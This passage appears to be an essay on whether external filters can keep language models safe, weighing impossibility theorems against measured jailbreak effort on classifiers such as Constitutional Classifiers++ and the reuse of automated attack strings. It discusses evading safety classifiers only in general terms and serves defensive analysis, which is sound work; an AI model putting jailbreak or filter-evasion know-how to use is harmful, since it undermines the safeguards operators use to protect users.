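Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe. Their theorems rule out a filter that works for every possible model, but a company screening its own model needs only a filter that works for that model, which the theorems don't prove impossible.

Neither set of results measures how much work it takes to evade a particular classifier, and defenders can benefit from increasing that work. Glukhov and colleagues argue that filtering is a computer security problem, and that engineers manage other unsolvable security problems with access controls and monitoring. The only universal jailbreak found against the exchange classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++* took 100 hours, while those found against the older pair of classifiers took an average of 27. One case is weak evidence of a general increase, but operators can measure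 progress this way without a proof of robustness.

Making attacks more difficult protects less when attackers can reuse what they find. Zhu and colleagues got 135 different attack strings from a single run of the strongest automated attack they tested. A malware author can similarly use one packing tool on many programs. Chatbot operators have one advantage because they can update the classifier on their own servers for every user at once, while an antivirus update has to reach each computer separately.
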